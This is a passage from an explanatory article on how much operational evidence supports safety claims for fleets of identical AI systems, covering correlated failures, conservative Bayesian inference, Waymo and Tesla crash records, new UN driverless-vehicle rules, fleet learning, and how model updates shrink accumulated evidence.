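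In a fleet with one model, failures are correlated across integrators too, because every copy has the same weights, whereas human drivers have different weaknesses. Suppose each of 1,000 copies fails on one day in 1,000. If the copies fail independently, the developer sees about one failure a day. If they all fail on the same days, for example because attackers have discovered a new trick, the developer sees no failures on most days and 1,000 on a bad one. In the second case, the fleet has a 61% chance of completing 500 days without a failure. The developer could then point to 500,000 failure-free days of operation and calculate an upper limit of 6 per million on the daily failure rate. But it has observed only 500 independent days, which support a limit of 0.6%.

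A failure at one integrator is also a useful warning to the others, because their copies share the same weights and probably have the same weakness. A failure therefore reveals more about other configurations than a clean session does.

### Proven in use, and conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers have long counted past operation as evidence of safety. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 and the car standard ISO 26262 both allow "proven in use" arguments, in which a component's history of safe operation supports its use in a new system. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that assessors often either accept this history in full, which may make them overconfident, or discard it and repeat expensive tests.

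Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in the 1990s that no feasible amount of operation would be enough by itself to show that a system meets the strictest safety targets, so the assessor would also need other evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that evidence with operating experience. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to Kalra and Paddock's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

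The assessor begins with a target failure rate, ε, and a prior confidence, θ, that the system meets it. Zhao and colleagues use a target 100 times safer than human drivers. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would also need a probability for every other possible failure rate, and when failures are rare, those extra guesses can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every set of probabilities that fits the stated belief and uses the least favourable one. For a record without failures, that means placing the confidence θ exactly at the target and all the remaining doubt just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to claim. To reach 95% confidence, the system then needs this many clean miles or sessions:

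n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

The 19 comes from 95% confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence already has odds of 9 to 1, so the record only has to roughly double them.

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' mileages for prior confidence of 90% and 10%. The remaining figures come from the same formula, including those for a hypothetical agent with a claimed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 sessions and a target of 1 in a million.

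| Prior confidence that the system meets its target | Car: miles without a death | Agent: sessions without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 50% | 273 million | 29,700 |
| 10% | 476 million | 51,900 |
| None used (the 3/n rule) | 275 million | 30,000 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the required driving by three-quarters, but the developer has to justify that confidence without using the driving record. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out. Confidence could also come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The payment service's $200 limit would be a similar safeguard for the refund agent discussed earlier. It is much harder to justify 90% confidence in a language model's own judgement, because nobody has a long record of comparable models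 that met a one-in-a-million target. If the assessor has prior evidence only for the target, ε, no amount of failure-free operation will support a stricter claim.

A method that is conservative for one claim may be optimistic for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the least favourable assumptions depend on the claim, the evidence and the statistical model. An assessor can't reuse the assumptions calculated for the average failure rate to assess the chance of a year without failures.

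The records also need to distinguish between kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Separating the two kinds of failure makes no difference until the monitor makes a mistake. If its first mistake comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, an analysis that separates them can require about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one that lumps them together. An integrator that logs both wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals as "errors" could similarly regain confidence much too soon.

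*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a new system, yet that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy it. Developers usually start small and expand as the record grows, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping", according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). A simplified calculation shows why the steps should be small. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, n clean sessions give a chance of about n ÷ (n + m) that the next m will also be clean. After 10,000 clean sessions, that chance is 91% for another 1,000, 50% for another 10,000, and 1% for another million. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead of assuming equal starting probabilities.

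### Records from cars and robots

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the best-documented record of any driverless fleet. Over its first 7.1 million miles without a human driver, its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below a human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

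Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against a tougher benchmark, newer cars with driver-assistance features.

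Waymo's driverless record is strong evidence about injuries and weaker evidence about deaths. The fleet reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the 2015 US rates RAND gave in testimony, human drivers would injure about 156 people and kill about two over that distance. An 80% reduction in injuries would be unmistakable. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have an 11% chance of causing no deaths over the same distance, so even a record of zero deaths would be weaker evidence. National rates are also only a rough benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly in a few cities.

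Tesla has many more cars on the road, but its record is harder to interpret. The cars have several generations of computers and cameras, so a single crash rate combines results from hardware that may perform differently. In most of the cars, a human supervises the software and may prevent a crash it would have caused. Raw crash counts can also overstate Tesla's risk. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Tesla accounts for most US crash reports involving driver-assistance systems, but attributes this more to fleet size than to a higher risk per mile.

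Tesla's own comparisons have drawn the opposite criticism, that they compare assisted driving, much of it on motorways, with an average for all roads. Suppose everyone has 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 3 on city streets. A fleet that does 90% of its driving on motorways has 1.2 crashes per million miles, while drivers who do 30% of theirs on motorways have 2.4. The fleet appears twice as safe although it is no safer on either kind of road. A developer could mislead itself in the same way by pooling results from a cautious office assistant with those from an agent that runs code.

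Robots have much shorter records. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) reports tests of seven general-purpose robot control models at seven academic institutions. Evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings, and compared two models at a time in more than 600 paired trials. This ranked the models more accurately than conventional tests at a single site, so variety across sites was worth more than strict standardisation. But all the sites used the DROID robot platform, so the results provide little evidence about other hardware. The sample is also small for a safety claim. If the pairs gave each model about 170 runs, even a perfect record would only support an upper limit of about 1.8% on the failure rate.

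### Regulators and in-service evidence

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case, show that its system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, and keep monitoring and reporting on vehicles in service. The drafts relied more on these duties than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the regulations take effect in January 2027.

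Regulators are discussing whether approval of a driving system could carry over from one vehicle to another. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper from October 2026 on approving the system as a separate unit. This could spare manufacturers from repeating the same assessment for each type of vehicle. But authorities might find it hard to divide the requirements between supplier and manufacturer, suppliers might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. The paper therefore suggests sharing the approval of safety management while still validating the system in actual vehicles. The evidence on conditions of use supports a similar division of work between developers and integrators.

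Under a Dutch proposal for handling updates, authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes instead of approving each new model. This would make corrections faster, but it would replace evidence about the new model with evidence about the company.

Near misses accumulate faster than crashes. European Commission researchers studied a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near misses, and found that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. Near misses could give early evidence about a new version if they predict its crashes as well as they predicted those in the dataset.

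National rules are at different stages. China is preparing mandatory standards that build on the UN regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The US is updating voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. Practice is also behind the rules, and in April 2026 Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

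### How a fleet learns

Fleet learning means using data from deployed copies of a model to improve it, then updating every copy. Its main advantage is access to cases so rare that a small integrator might wait years to see one.

A developer can't review everything its fleet records, so it sets triggers for what to keep. A car might save the seconds around a sudden stop or a moment when the driver takes over. An agent might save sessions in which a tool rejected its request or an accountant later reversed its refund. People, or a stronger model with more time, then label each case with what the system should have done. The developer adds these cases to the training data, retrains the model, and tests it on similar cases held out of training. It must also retest the model on ordinary work, because Lanus and colleagues found that making some combinations more common in training can reduce performance.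 Triggers miss any failure that leaves no trace, such as a wrongful refund that nobody reports.

Before release, the developer can run the new version in shadow mode, where it receives the same live inputs as the current version but can't act on them. If the two versions choose differently in 1,000 of a million sessions, reviewers can examine only those 1,000, but they won't see the mistakes that both versions make.

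Reviewers must also decide which version was right, and they often can't tell from the outcome. Salako and Muhammad point out that a car staying safe after braking doesn't show that it needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and their answer depends on the simulation they use. This is harder with agents, because once the new version would have called a different tool, the rest of the live session no longer matches what it would have received.

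### How much evidence survives a change

A developer may want to use its existing driving record as evidence for a new city, a new set of sensors or a new version of the model. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more fatality-free miles a car would need after the first 69 million, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new city or version is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new city or version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
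|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the number required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to think that the old version met its target, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

This matters even for Waymo, whose 170.7 million driverless miles to the end of 2025 came from four metropolitan areas. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo's service was open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, with London planned for later that year. Waymo has also changed its vehicles and sensors. The mileage alone can't show that the new conditions or equipment are no worse, so each change requires a separate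 argument.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which a car moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

Frequent updates therefore cap the evidence a fleet can accumulate. Suppose a developer releases a new version after every million sessions, and a share r of the accumulated evidence carries over each time. The total approaches 1 million ÷ (1 − r) sessions. If half carries over, the fleet never has more than 2 million sessions' worth of evidence. A rare configuration with ten sessions per version never has more than 20, which support a limit of 14%.

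Extrapolating past improvement doesn't solve this. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo data on how often human drivers took over from software that kept changing. Their 2020 paper recommends such forecasts for planning but not for safety decisions. A trend describes how earlier updates turned out, and the next update may turn out differently.

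Updating can still be worthwhile because failures harm customers, whereas a shorter record only makes safety harder to prove. Suppose the current version fails once in 10,000 sessions and a correction would reduce this to once in 100,000. Even with a 2% chance that the update introduces a fault appearing once in 1,000 sessions, the expected failure rate is about 3 in 100,000, less than a third of the old one, so keeping the old version to protect its record would be a mistake. Releasing the update in stages also limits the harm if it turns out badly.

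However, this calculation is about average use, and an update can help the popular configurations while harming a few rare ones. The benefit of fixing a fault also depends on how often it causes a failure. Zhao describes a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Changing the software can introduce a new fault in either case.

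Developers should therefore correct frequent or severe failures immediately and save minor corrections for occasional releases. They could also keep an older version available for customers, such as hospitals, that need a long record with the same model. After an update, developers can quickly re-establish a claim about the fleet average. A fleet with a million independent sessions a day could support a limit of 1 in 100,000 again within a day, but a configuration with ten sessions a month would need two and a half years without an update to support a limit of 1%.
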